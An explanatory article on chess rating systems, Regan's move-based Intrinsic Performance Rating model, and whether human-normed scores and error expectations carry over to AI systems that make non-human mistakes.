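# Human skill ratings applied to AI systems that make non-human mistakes

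## How ratings turn results and mistakes into one number

A skill rating is a number that summarises how well someone performs at a game or task compared with other people. Chess federations and programming-contest sites publish ratings for their competitors, and examination boards report percentiles, which give the share of candidates with a lower score. These scales are human-normed, meaning that their numbers are informative only as comparisons with how other people perform.

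Developers now report results for AI systems on the same scales. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report for GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text). OpenAI, its developer, compared the model's results on academic and professional exams with the distribution of human scores. Whether such a number means the same thing for a program as for a person depends on what goes into it. Chess is a good place to examine this because its ratings follow an explicit formula and computers can check every move as well as the final result.

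### From results to a rating

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the system that most chess organisations use. An Elo rating is a number estimated from results, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the expected score is the average a player should make per game over many games. For a player rated d points below the opponent:

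expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The opponent's expected score is whatever remains up to 1.

- For a gap of 100 points, 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, so the weaker player expects 1/2.78, or 36%.
- For a gap of 200 points, the power is about 3.16 and the expected score is 1/4.16, or 24%.
- For a gap of 400 points, the power is exactly 10 and the expected score is 1/11, or 9%.

The conversion table in the world chess federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) has the same values at 100 and 200 points but 8% at 400, because it follows a slightly different curve.

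After each rating period, the federation subtracts each player's expected score from their actual score, multiplies the difference by a factor K, and adds the result to their rating. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established players rated below 2400. A player rated 1600 who beats a player rated 1800 gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points. If the 1600 player lost, they would lose about 5. A player's rating stops moving steadily up or down when their results match the predictions.

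Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, describe what the bands of the scale mean among people:

| Elo rating | Typical holder |
|---|---|
| 600–1200 | "Bright beginner" |
| 1200–1800 | Regular club player |
| 1800–2200 | Expert |
| 2200–2500 | Master |
| 2500 to above 2800 | Grandmaster, up to the world's best |

FIDE (2021) set similar thresholds for its titles, at 2200 for Candidate Master and 2300 for FIDE Master. In November 2004, fewer than 2% of United States Chess Federation members were rated 2200 or higher (USCF, 2004).

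These descriptions come from the players, not the formula. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a federation could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. FIDE calls the scale "arbitrary". *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference* (Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, 2009) explains that Elo differences have meaning within a pool of players, but ratings from separate pools are not comparable. A newcomer must play an opponent of known rating, called an anchor, to get a place on the scale. The benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025), for instance, places language models by their results against chess engines whose ratings it holds fixed.

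Di Fatta and colleagues also state two assumptions behind such systems: a single value describes a player's strength, and expected results depend only on the difference between two players' values. If Anna is rated 200 points above Ben, she should score 3.16 times as many points as he does in their games. If Ben is rated 200 above Carl, the same ratio applies to them. Anna should then outscore Carl by 3.16 × 3.16, or 10 to 1, even if they have never played each other. Human players fit this pattern well enough for federations to rely on it, but some programs may not. For example, some Go programs that outrank champions lose to a simple strategy.

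A rating also leaves out how a player reached a score. The Stockfish project, which develops one of the strongest chess engines (programs that play and evaluate chess), gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, which the formula converts into a lead of about 60 points. A player who won 58 games, lost 41 and drew one would get the same lead. The difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a player for a game that must not be lost.

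According to the same project, it is almost impossible to rate Stockfish on the human scale. Some engine rating lists have put it above 4000, but those lists use their own pools of players. To link them to the human pool, people would need at least a few draws and wins against Stockfish. If 4000 were a human-scale rating, a grandmaster rated 2800 could expect to score about one point in a thousand games against Stockfish.

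### From moves to errors

Results reveal a player's skill slowly, because each game has only three possible outcomes. The moves contain much more information, and a chess engine can judge them. It searches through possible moves and replies, assigns values to the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best value against the opponent's best play. Engines express these values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 traditionally meant an advantage worth a pawn and a half.

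The error of a move is the value that the player gives up by choosing it. Regan and colleagues calculate this as v − v′, where v is the value of the engine's best move and v′ is the value of the position after the move played, both from the same player's side. If the best move keeps an advantage of +50 centipawns and the player's move leads to −120, the loss is 170 centipawns. The average loss is the sum of the losses divided by the number of positions. Regan's method uses such losses to estimate a rating from the moves alone.

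These figures depend partly on the choice of engine and on the threshold for a blunder, a single error large enough to change the likely result. Regan and colleagues found that versions of Stockfish gave values about 1.5 times as large as most other programs did. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) sets the blunder threshold at 400 centipawns, while *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts any move that leads to a strictly worse outcome under perfect play.

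How much a centipawn loss hurts a player's chances also depends on the position. Lichess, a free chess website, converts centipawns into winning chances with a curve based on real games. On that curve, a player who loses 300 centipawns in an equal position falls from a 50% chance of winning to about 25%, while a player who slips from +1000 to +700 falls only from about 97.5% to 93%.

The practical value of a centipawn, unlike that of a physical unit, depends on who has to play the position. Lichess bases its curve for converting centipawns into winning chances on games between people rated 2300. Stockfish now scales its values so that +100 centipawns corresponds to a 50% chance of winning when the engine plays itself.

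Average loss has the same weakness as the rating because it is also a single number. Suppose two players each make 40 moves. One loses 10 centipawns on every move, while the other plays 39 perfect moves and loses 400 centipawns on the remaining one. Both have an average loss of 10, but only the second player has blundered, and in an equal position that blunder probably decides the game. Telling them apart requires an error profile, which shows how often a player or system errs, how badly, and in which situations. The same problem occurs outside chess. *CogBattery* (2026), a comparison of language models and people on psychological tasks, found that models could show the same overall effects as people while making different errors.

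### Predicting results and inferring reliability

People infer from a rating both how a player will score against others in the rated pool and what the player can be trusted to do. A player rated 1500 should score about 24% against players rated 1700. A club captain who hears "1500" also expects someone who knows the rules, recaptures pieces and has a few openings ready. Such a player may well miss a two-move combination that wins a knight, but does not forget how a bishop moves.

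The captain's expectations come from long experience with people of that rating, not from the formula, which includes nothing about bishops. The captain is therefore also assuming that players with equal ratings tend to make similar mistakes.

Some evidence supports this assumption for human players. *Assessing Human Error* looked at blunders in chess positions simple enough for computers to have solved exactly. It fitted a model in which a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The best-fitting c was about 15 for players on an internet chess server and about 100 for grandmasters. In a position with ten sound moves and ten blunders, the internet players would therefore blunder about 6% of the time and the grandmasters about 1%. Stronger players make fewer gross errors, so a person's rating is a fair guide to both their strength and how often they blunder.

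For programs, the link between rating and mistakes is looser, even in chess. Regan and colleagues report that engines blunder less than people do after adjusting for the difference in playing strength, so someone who reads an engine's rating like a person's will expect too many blunders. It is also possible to expect too few. Imagine a program that plays like a master rated 2200 in 51% of its games and in the rest gives away its queen and loses. It scores about half the points against opponents rated 1500, so games against them would give it a rating of 1500. That rating correctly predicts further results against those opponents. But against beginners rated 800, a person rated 1500 should score 98%, while this program would score 51%. Against masters rated 2200, the person should score 2% and the program about 25%. The rating would therefore mislead the captain about the program's mistakes,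 and the formula would mispredict its results against weaker or stronger opponents.

Experiments confirm that people carry the assumption over to AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared people with ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems they found easy. A problem's difficulty for people had no correlation with whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to fail more often on problems that people find hard. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected predictions of another person's answers.

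The assumption can also make people undervalue a system. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the less understandable mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot, although most of its answers were highly useful.

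Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that choosing the more capable of two models can lead to more wrong answers. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination that would be very unusual in a student. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems may trust it with all of mathematics, and it then gives more wrong answers than the first, which the user trusted only with arithmetic. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people still expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated after observing that they are not.

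### A strong and a weak form of the doubt

The strong version of the doubt is that a human-normed score is meaningless when an AI system earns it. Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a value, but the robot has no pulse. Test designers select and weight questions by studying how a defined group of people answers them. A language model is not in that group, so its score lacks the intended meaning until someone shows that the test works the same way for the model as for those people, a condition called measurement invariance.

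This argument concerns hidden traits such as intelligence and personality, and it is less clear how far it applies to chess. A rating summarises results and does not have to measure a trait, and the next hundred games can prove its predictions wrong. If a program rated 1500 goes on to score 24% against players rated 1700, the prediction was right, whatever happened inside the program. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably under suitable conditions. To dismiss ratings altogether, a critic would have to show that AI systems' results depend so heavily on the opponent or the task that the formula fails too, as it does for the invented program above.

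The weak form is that a rating may predict a system's average results against familiar opponents but not how badly it will play in its worst game. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists a version of this problem among common evaluation errors: treating average accuracy as a measure of fitness for high-stakes use, where how a system fails matters as much as how often.

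The weak form also leaves room for the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss an ability because a model does not achieve it in a human way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this as much as against reading human traits into a model too easily. It also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. A federation does not withdraw a club player's rating over one lost queen, and by the same standard one bizarre move does not void a program's rating. Such a move is a reason to check how often similar ones occur, and against which opponents the program's results still follow the rating formula.

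## Estimating chess strength from the errors in each move

Measuring how often a player makes bizarre or costly moves requires analyzing the games move by move. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a chess master, developed a statistical method for this with Guy Haworth of the University of Reading and others. It produces an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), a chess rating estimated from the moves alone.

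Regan (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may play only 50 games a year, but that those games contain about 1,500 decisions worth analysing.

### From engine values to move probabilities

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) models a player by assigning a probability to every legal move in each position. The probabilities depend on how good the moves are and on two numbers, s and c, that describe the player.

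An engine first evaluates all the reasonable moves. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3, the top program on a major engine rating list from 2007 to 2010, searching to a depth of 13 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). An earlier study by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko had evaluated only the move played and the engine's top-ranked move. Evaluating the other moves as well shows how hard the choice was. If five moves are almost equally good and the rest are much worse, a competent player should choose each of the five about 20% of the time, but the same player should find a single standout move far more often.

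The next step is to scale the differences in value. In more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that players lost more per move when the position was further from equality. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, report that the average loss almost doubled between near-equal positions and positions where the player led by 0.5 to 0.6 pawns. It seemed strange to them that strong masters would play half as well with a small lead. They concluded that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the overall advantage. The model therefore gives each small change in value less weight the further the position is from equality:

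δ = ∫ 1 / (1 + |z|) dz, taken from the value of the move to the value of the best move, in pawns

If both values are on the same side of zero, δ is the difference in ln(1 + |z|) between them. A move that loses half a pawn in a level position has a scaled loss of ln(1.5), or 0.41, while a move that reduces a lead from 3.0 to 2.5 pawns has a scaled loss of 0.13. The scaling also reduces the difference between large errors. From a level position, a two-pawn error counts as 1.10 and a five-pawn error as 1.79, which makes sense if either one loses the game.

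In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan mention two other possible reasons for the pattern. Players who are ahead may avoid risky lines, and engines may see a win more clearly once one side has a large advantage. Whatever the reason, the formula comes from games between people, and a program may not follow the same pattern.

A curve then converts each scaled loss into a number u between 0 and 1:

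u = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

The best move has δ = 0, so u = 1. The parameter s, for sensitivity, is the scaled loss at which u has fallen to 0.37. A player with a small s notices small differences in value. The parameter c, for consistency, controls how steeply u falls, and a higher c makes it fall faster beyond s, so the player makes fewer large errors. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) links s to positional skill and c to the avoidance of large errors, which are most common in tactical games.

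With values of s and c typical of players rated 2700, a scaled loss of 0.1 gives u = 0.33, and a scaled loss of 1.0 gives u = 0.03. For players rated 1600, the same losses give 0.45 and 0.11. The values of u for the two groups differ moderately at the smaller loss and by a factor of more than four at the larger one.

The last step turns u into probabilities. The obvious method would be to divide each u by the sum of them all, but Regan and Haworth got better results from a rule that makes each probability a power of the best move's probability:

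p = p₀^(1/u), with p₀ chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose the best move has a probability of 0.6. A move with u = 0.5 then has a probability of 0.6², or 36%, and a move with u = 0.1 has 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If probabilities were proportional to u, the move with u = 0.1 would have a probability of 6%, so the power rule makes bad moves much rarer in positions like this one. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) says that the usual alternative in AI, which makes each probability a multiple of the best move's, does not work for chess.

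The model also assumes that each move is independent of the last, although players follow plans over several moves. It uses no chess knowledge beyond the engine's values.

### Fitting the model to players in each rating band

Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated within about 10 points of a round number such as 2400 or 2500. The main set came from 2006–2009 and covered ratings from 1600 to 2700. Two smaller sets came from 1991–1994 and 1976–1979. Together they contained over 6,000 games, with at least 5,000 positions for each rating band. The researchers left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns.

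They then fitted s and c to each band. For each position, the model's move probabilities can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with the best move first. If the model is right, the players' choices should fall in the first 30% of the line about 30% of the time, in the first 60% about 60% of the time, and so on. The researchers chose the s and c that came closest to this across the whole line.

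Two better-known methods worked less well. One matched only the average loss and the share of best moves, and it mispredicted how often players chose the second-best move, third-best and so on. The other, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the observed moves most probable, but its predictions of the average loss and the share of best moves were far off. If the model described players exactly, all three methods should give nearly the same answer with enough data. Their answers differ, so the two-parameter curve is only an approximation, even for people.

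The table shows results for 2006–2009 from Regan and Haworth, with the ratings that Regan later calculated from each pair of parameters.

| Players' Elo | s | c | Best move chosen (predicted / actual) | Average scaled loss (predicted / actual) | Rating from s and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 | 2690 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 | 2422 |
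| 2200 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 49.4% / 48.3% | 0.089 / 0.092 | 2213 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46.9% / 46.1% | 0.110 / 0.115 | 1909 |
| 1800 | 0.146 | 0.442 | 46.4% / 45.4% | 0.117 / 0.122 | 1785 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 | 1561 |

Players rated 2700 chose the engine's top move 56% of the time, and players rated 1600 chose it 43% of the time. The average loss was more than twice as large for the lower-rated players. Strong players therefore differ from weak ones more in how much they lose when they miss the best move than in how often they find it.

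The predictions are close, but they are for the same games the researchers used to fit the model. In every rating band below 2700, the model also slightly overestimated how many best moves the players made and slightly underestimated their losses.

Another weakness is the playing strength of the judge, Rybka, which Regan and Haworth estimated at about 2650 to 2700 at this depth. A set of slides on the method, also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, says the judge should be 200 to 400 points stronger than the players. Rybka met that condition for club players and most masters, but not for the top rating bands. Later versions of the model used stronger engines.

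### From two parameters to one rating

A player's games produce a pair of numbers, and a rating is one number. Regan's solution is to ask how much a player with that pair would lose, on average, on a fixed set of positions. He compares this to the chess magazine feature in which readers choose moves from a master's game, add up points and look up their level in a table. His version of the table is a straight line, which he fitted to the six human rating bands from 2200 to 2700:

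IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × expected average scaled loss

An expected loss of 0.0572 pawns, the figure for the 2700 band, gives a rating of about 2690. Each additional 0.01 pawns of loss lowers the rating by 154 points.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fit s and c to the player's moves.
2. Use them to calculate the expected average loss on the fixed set of positions, which comes from world championship games.
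3. Convert that loss into a rating with the line.
4. Use s and c again to calculate how much the average loss would vary by chance on the player's own moves.
5. Convert that variation into rating points and report a range of two standard deviations on either side.

Early tests suggested that these ranges were too narrow, so Regan multiplies their width by 1.4 to allow for errors in the model and moves that are not independent. With 7,032 moves from players rated 2700, the adjusted range runs from 2632 to 2748. The range for a single player in a single event is much wider. In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas calculated an IPR of 2534 for Vladimir Kramnik in the 2008 world championship match, with a range of 2246 to 2821 based on 274 moves. Kramnik's official rating was 2772.

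Simpler methods compare players' average losses on different positions, which favours a player who steers for quiet positions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Regan and Biswas criticise Guid and Bratko for this. Calculating every player's expected loss on the same fixed set of positions makes the comparison fairer.

The best test of the method uses world championship matches, because the model's training games came only from tournaments and mostly from weaker players. Regan and Biswas analysed 21,397 moves from the matches between 1972 and 2012. The players' average rating, weighted by number of moves, was 2730. The IPR for all the moves together was 2728, with a range of 2699 to 2756.

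IPRs matched ratings less closely in individual matches. The IPR was 102 points below the players' average rating for the 1993 match and 190 points above it for the 2012 match. At the 2011 Canadian Open, Regan, Macieja and Haworth found an average IPR of 2551 for the 32 players who had one, close to the 2520 implied by their results. But one player whose results implied a rating of 2342 had an IPR of 2791, and another whose results implied 2595 had an IPR of 2152. For people, then, the method is accurate over large groups of games but only rough for one player in one event.

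The method is also less accurate outside the range of ratings used to fit the line. It gave the 2000 band a rating of 1909, and even the widened error range stopped at 1989. The line gives perfect play a rating of 3571. A 2013 revision has slightly different constants (3475 and 13,896). The two lines differ by only 5 points at an expected loss of 0.06 pawns, which is typical of grandmasters, but by 96 points at zero loss, where no human games exist that could show which line is closer.

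### Players off the human line

The scaling of losses, the choice of curve and the conversion to a rating are all based on human players, whose values of s and c cover only a small part of the possible range. In the 2011 data, s more than doubled between the strongest and weakest bands while c stayed between 0.43 and 0.55. The pairs of s and c for successive bands lie close to a line, which Regan, Macieja and Haworth call the "central artery".

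If a player's pair falls on this line, the rating has a clear human meaning, because people with that rating have roughly the same s and c. Regan, Macieja and Haworth describe two ways to rate a player whose pair is off the line. One is to find the nearest point on the line, and the other, which they adopted, is to use the expected average loss described above. With either method, people with the resulting rating don't typically make the same pattern of errors as the player.

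As a simplified example of how different the patterns can be, suppose a player repeatedly chooses among three moves, which lose 0, 0.3 and 2.0 pawns. The example treats these losses as already scaled and divides each u by the sum of the three u values instead of using the power rule.

| | Player A (s = 0.5, c = 1) | Player B (s = 0.12, c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| u for the three moves | 1, 0.549, 0.018 | 1, 0.236, 0.046 |
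| Chance of the best move | 64% | 78% |
| Chance of the 0.3-pawn error | 35% | 18% |
| Chance of the two-pawn error | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Chance of at least one two-pawn error in 40 moves | 38% | 77% |

Player A's average loss is 0.350 × 0.3 + 0.0117 × 2.0, or 0.128 pawns. The chance of at least one two-pawn error in 40 moves is 1 − (1 − 0.0117)^40, or 38%. If all the positions in Regan's fixed set were like this one, both players would get a rating of about 1600 from his line. Player B finds the best move more often than Player A, but is twice as likely to make a two-pawn error during the game.

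The same contrast appears under the power rule, where a player with s = 0.5 and c = 1 and a player with s = 0.22 and c = 0.4 both lose about 0.12 pawns per move. The first player finds the best move 60% of the time and practically never makes the two-pawn error. The second finds the best move 68% of the time but makes the two-pawn error 1.4% of the time, which means a 42% chance of making it at least once in 40 moves.

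None of the human rating bands has a c anywhere near 1, so Player A would make far fewer blunders than people rated 1600. A system with a lower c than people of the same rating would make more blunders than they do. This matters when the model is used to rate chess engines, as Regan has also done.

Individual people also deviate from the line. Regan's 2025 slides compare Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal, who tied for first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979. A newer version of the model, with a different engine as judge, gives Karpov s = 0.016 and c = 0.307, and Tal s = 0.026 and c = 0.365. Karpov was more sensitive to small differences, as his reputation as a positional player suggests. But the model also implies that Tal, who was famous for wild attacks, made fewer large mistakes. Karpov's IPR was 2625 ± 155 and Tal's was 2730 ± 185. These ranges are wide, so the comparison is only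 suggestive, but it illustrates how two people can have similar ratings with different error profiles.

After finding the best s and c for a player, a researcher can check how well the model fits by comparing the predicted and actual frequencies of second-best moves, third-best moves and so on, as Regan and Biswas do. A poor match would mean that no values of s and c describe the player well. The error range on the IPR doesn't account for this problem, because its calculation assumes that the fitted model is roughly correct.

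### Chess moves as test questions

Regan and Biswas compare the model with psychometrics, the statistical theory behind educational and psychological tests. In the Rasch model, a standard tool in that field, each person has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent. Test designers estimate b from many people's answers. In this model, a question is hard if people of a given ability often get it wrong.

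Regan's model describes a person with two parameters, s and c, instead of one, and it does not require difficulty ratings for positions in advance. Each move resembles an answer to a multiple-choice question, with partial credit based on the engine's evaluation. The difficulty of a position is the average loss the model predicts for a player with given values of s and c.

This is practical because most chess positions occur only once, so nobody can collect hundreds of answers to them. But Regan and Biswas acknowledge the drawback that a position's difficulty then depends on the player. One position may be harder than another for someone with a low c and easier for someone with a high c. The Rasch model rules this out, because it assumes that if one question is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone. If AI systems find different questions hard than people do, as Dreyfuss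 and Raux found with school mathematics, then a scale with one difficulty for each question cannot describe both.

Engine values also don't fully reflect what makes a position hard for people. In his 2025 slides, Regan calculates separate IPRs according to how long players spent on a move. At the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, players rated 2000 to 2200 had an IPR of 3235 on moves that took them at most 10 seconds and 1460 on moves that took 5 to 10 minutes. At a world championship for children under eight, the players had an average rating of 1596 and an overall IPR of 1525, but their IPR was 2860 on moves that took at most 10 seconds.

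Eight-year-olds' quick moves received an IPR near world-champion level, probably because people move quickly when the right move is obvious and slowly when they are in trouble. By selecting quick moves, Regan also selected easy positions, and the calculation on a fixed set of positions did not fully correct for this. An IPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the moves are a fair sample of the player's decisions.

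### Mistakes that take longer to refute

A position can be hard because a bad move looks good at first, as when a trap makes a losing move attractive. The basic model cannot represent this well. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) explains that the model always treats the engine's top move as the most likely choice, whatever the player's rating.

*Depth of Satisficing* gives an example from the 2008 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight, apparently expecting to come out a pawn ahead. An engine also favoured the capture when it searched 9 to 14 half-moves ahead, and found Anand's winning reply only at a depth of 15. A model that uses only the final values counts Kramnik's move as a plain error, even though finding the flaw took a deep search.

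Regan first tried to add a third parameter for how deeply a player thinks. The fitting procedure found many different solutions, and this parameter often drifted towards zero regardless of the players' skill. Regan's student Tamal Biswas measured the depth of the position instead.

In *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, Biswas and Regan define a move's swing by subtracting its scaled loss at the greatest search depth from its scaled loss at each depth, then adding up the differences. A move with a positive swing looks worse at first than it is, while a trap has a negative swing.

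Players rated 2700 found the best move 72% of the time when its swing was below 1, but only 29% of the time when its swing was between 4 and 5. For players rated 2200, the figures were 62% and 21%. The 2700-rated players were therefore less than half as likely to find a high-swing best move as the 2200-rated players were to find a low-swing one.

Swing also helps to explain why players in the 2011 data favored the move an engine listed first when it rated two moves as exactly equal. They chose that move 58% of the time, although they could not see the list. Biswas and Regan found that the first move in such ties had a lower average swing, 1.27 against 1.99, because it had usually looked good from the start of the search.

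Regan and Biswas then studied the mistakes alone. They borrowed the idea of satisficing from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for a search that stops at the first option that seems good enough. If an engine prefers a bad move up to depth 14 and rejects it at depth 15, they say the player stopped at depth 14. For a large group of mistakes, they average the values of the moves played and of the best moves at each depth, and find the depth where the two averages cross.

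They applied this to 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 games, played between 2010 and 2014 by people rated from about 1300 to 2800. The crossing point rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the best players. It was lower between moves 26 and 40, when players are often short of time, than between moves 9 and 25. According to the abstract of the full paper, *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016), the method distinguishes players "solely on moves where they erred".

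The published evidence shows that averages over many thousands of mistakes separate one rating band from another. In a forum thread titled *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, Regan went further and concluded that he and Biswas could estimate someone's rating from their big mistakes alone. That evidence does not show that the few large mistakes in one person's games are enough for a useful estimate, and *Depth of Satisficing* gives no error range for an individual.

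Salant and Spenkuch (2024) developed a satisficing model, in which people choose an option that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. In this model, people make larger errors when judging the value of more complex options. The researchers tested it on hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players. The data matched its predictions and contradicted those of models in which people always pick the option they perceive as best.

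The depth of an AI system's mistakes could reveal non-human errors that its average loss does not. Strong human players mostly make mistakes that take a long search to refute. A program could have the average loss of a master and still occasionally leave its queen where the opponent can take it at once. An engine would expose that mistake within one or two half-moves, as it does with beginners' mistakes. A large gap between the rating implied by the average loss and the rating implied by the depth of the mistakes would be a sign that the program does not err like a person.

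### Simpler methods and neural networks

Haworth, Biswas and Regan rank methods by how much information they use. The simplest counts how often a player chooses the engine's move. It is easy to calculate but misleading when a player has little choice. In an 1889 game, Weiss matched the engine on all 26 moves analysed, which a naive test would treat as a sign of computer assistance. Regan's model accounts for the alternatives and shows that Weiss often had only one good move, so high agreement was to be expected.

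Average loss uses more information because it distinguishes small errors from large ones. It needs no training data, so it can give a result for any player, however unusual. But the result is in pawns, and converting it to a rating requires a comparison with the losses of rated people. That conversion depends on the new player making errors the way they do. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) describes the problem of putting different engines' evaluations on a common scale, which also affects IPRs.

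Neural networks can estimate ratings without engine values. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) used 1.2 million Lichess games, keeping 20% for testing and training a network on the rest. One part of the network reads the positions, and another combines them in sequence with the players' clock times. After each move, the network estimates both players' Lichess ratings.

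On the test games, the network's estimates were off by 182 points on average, compared with 346 points for guessing the mean rating every time. Without the clock times, the network's average error rose to 239 points. These figures are not directly comparable with the error ranges for IPRs, because the network estimates a rating from one game, and Lichess ratings come from a different pool than FIDE ratings.

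The network's estimates can be far off for players whose ratings are rare in its training data. Omori and Tadepalli describe a very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163. The network estimated their ratings at 1459 and 1460, close to the average of 1514 in the data. They attribute the error to the small number of such strong players in the data. They chose this game because the error was large, so it does not show how the network usually performs on strong players.

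A program with an unusual error profile could cause the same problem at any level of strength. The network has learned which moves and clock times go with which human ratings, but its training data includes few or no players who mix master-level moves with beginners' blunders. Its estimate for such a program may fall near the average or depend on whichever features resemble the training data. Using clock times adds another risk, since a program may spend the same time on every move.

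The methods therefore give different evidence of an unusual player. Regan's model provides s, c and a measure of fit, which a researcher can compare with those of people who have the same rating. With average loss, the researcher can count the large individual errors. The network estimates each player's rating after each move, and a sudden drop might indicate a blunder. In the one example that Omori and Tadepalli illustrate, however, the estimate fell only from 1255 to 1241 after a player left a knight where a bishop could take it.

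## Chess engines measured with a model fitted to people

Regan's model needs only a player's moves and an engine's values for the alternatives, so it can rate a program as easily as a person. Game results alone have become a poor way to compare people and engines, because the two seldom play each other. *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* (Haworth, 2007) proposed analysing existing games instead to place engines on FIDE's scale. In 2014 Regan and colleagues rated several groups of engines this way. They also checked whether engines make errors in the same situations as people, which affects what the ratings mean.

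The human games came from 208 tournaments between 2010 and 2012. These tournaments included every invitational all-play-all event with an average rating above 2450, as well as several national championships with weaker players. The 10,317 games supplied 726,120 positions after the opening moves. Four engines (Rybka 3, Houdini 4, Stockfish 5 and Komodo 6) each analysed every position, at search depths where they played at about a 2700 level.

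The engine games came from a website that runs matches between programs at world championship time limits. A third group, of 3,226 games, came from "freestyle" tournaments played between 2005 and 2008, in which people consulted engines, often several at once, and then chose the moves themselves.

### Where people and engines lose value

People's average loss per move grew steadily as the position moved away from equality, whichever of the four engines judged the moves. Players rated near 2200 lost about 0.1 pawns per move in level positions, 0.2 when 1.1 pawns ahead, and 0.3 when 1.1 pawns behind (Regan, 2024, *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024*). In games between engines, the ratios between such figures were about half as large. Engines that were ahead made nearly the same average error whatever the size of their lead.

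Engines lost more per move when they were behind. In a comment on *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan suggests that an engine a pawn down has usually missed something already. Such positions therefore tend to come from games in which the judging engine finds things the playing engine misses.

The model discounts errors in unbalanced positions to allow for a human weakness. An engine with a lead gets the same discount without having that weakness, so its rating may depend on how often it is ahead in the sample.

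Regan and colleagues also found that people score 2 to 3 percentage points less from positions of the same value when it is their turn to move. The gap was similar for players rated above 2700 and below 2300, and against stronger and weaker opponents. It did not appear in games between engines.

Their explanation is that the player to move has the first chance to blunder. A rough calculation gives a gap of about the right size. Suppose a position stays level until someone blunders, the player who blunders loses, and each move has a 4% chance of being a blunder, which is about the frequency of large mistakes in the human data. If E is the expected score of the player to move, then E = 0.96 × (1 − E), so E is about 0.49 and the opponent's expected score is about 0.51. Engines blunder so rarely that having to move first barely lowers their expected score.

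The remaining difference is in the positions that players steer towards. Regan and colleagues measured how forcing a set of positions is by calculating how often an imaginary player rated 2500 would choose the engine's top move. A high percentage means that there are often few reasonable alternatives to the best move. The figure was 54.5% for the human-computer teams and 50.0% for engines of the same period. The researchers say that games between people resemble the teams' games in this respect, but their tables for this measure include only teams and engines.

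### Ratings before and after move 60

Regan and colleagues compared the playing strength of chess engines and freestyle teams using 84 games from matches between seven leading engines of 2007–08, 90 games from a 2013 engine championship, and 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments. Because the engines' games were much longer than the teams', the researchers calculated each rating twice, once with all moves and once with only the first 60.

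| Players | Moves counted | Estimated rating | Range (two standard deviations) | Top move predicted for a 2500 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines, 2007–08 | All | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 50.0% |
| Engines, 2007–08 | To move 60 | 3056 | 3023–3088 | 51.7% |
| Human-computer teams | All | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 54.5% |
| Human-computer teams | To move 60 | 3112 | 3084–3141 | 54.9% |
| Engines, 2013 | All | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 48.0% |
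| Engines, 2013 | To move 60 | 3096 | 3072–3120 | 48.9% |

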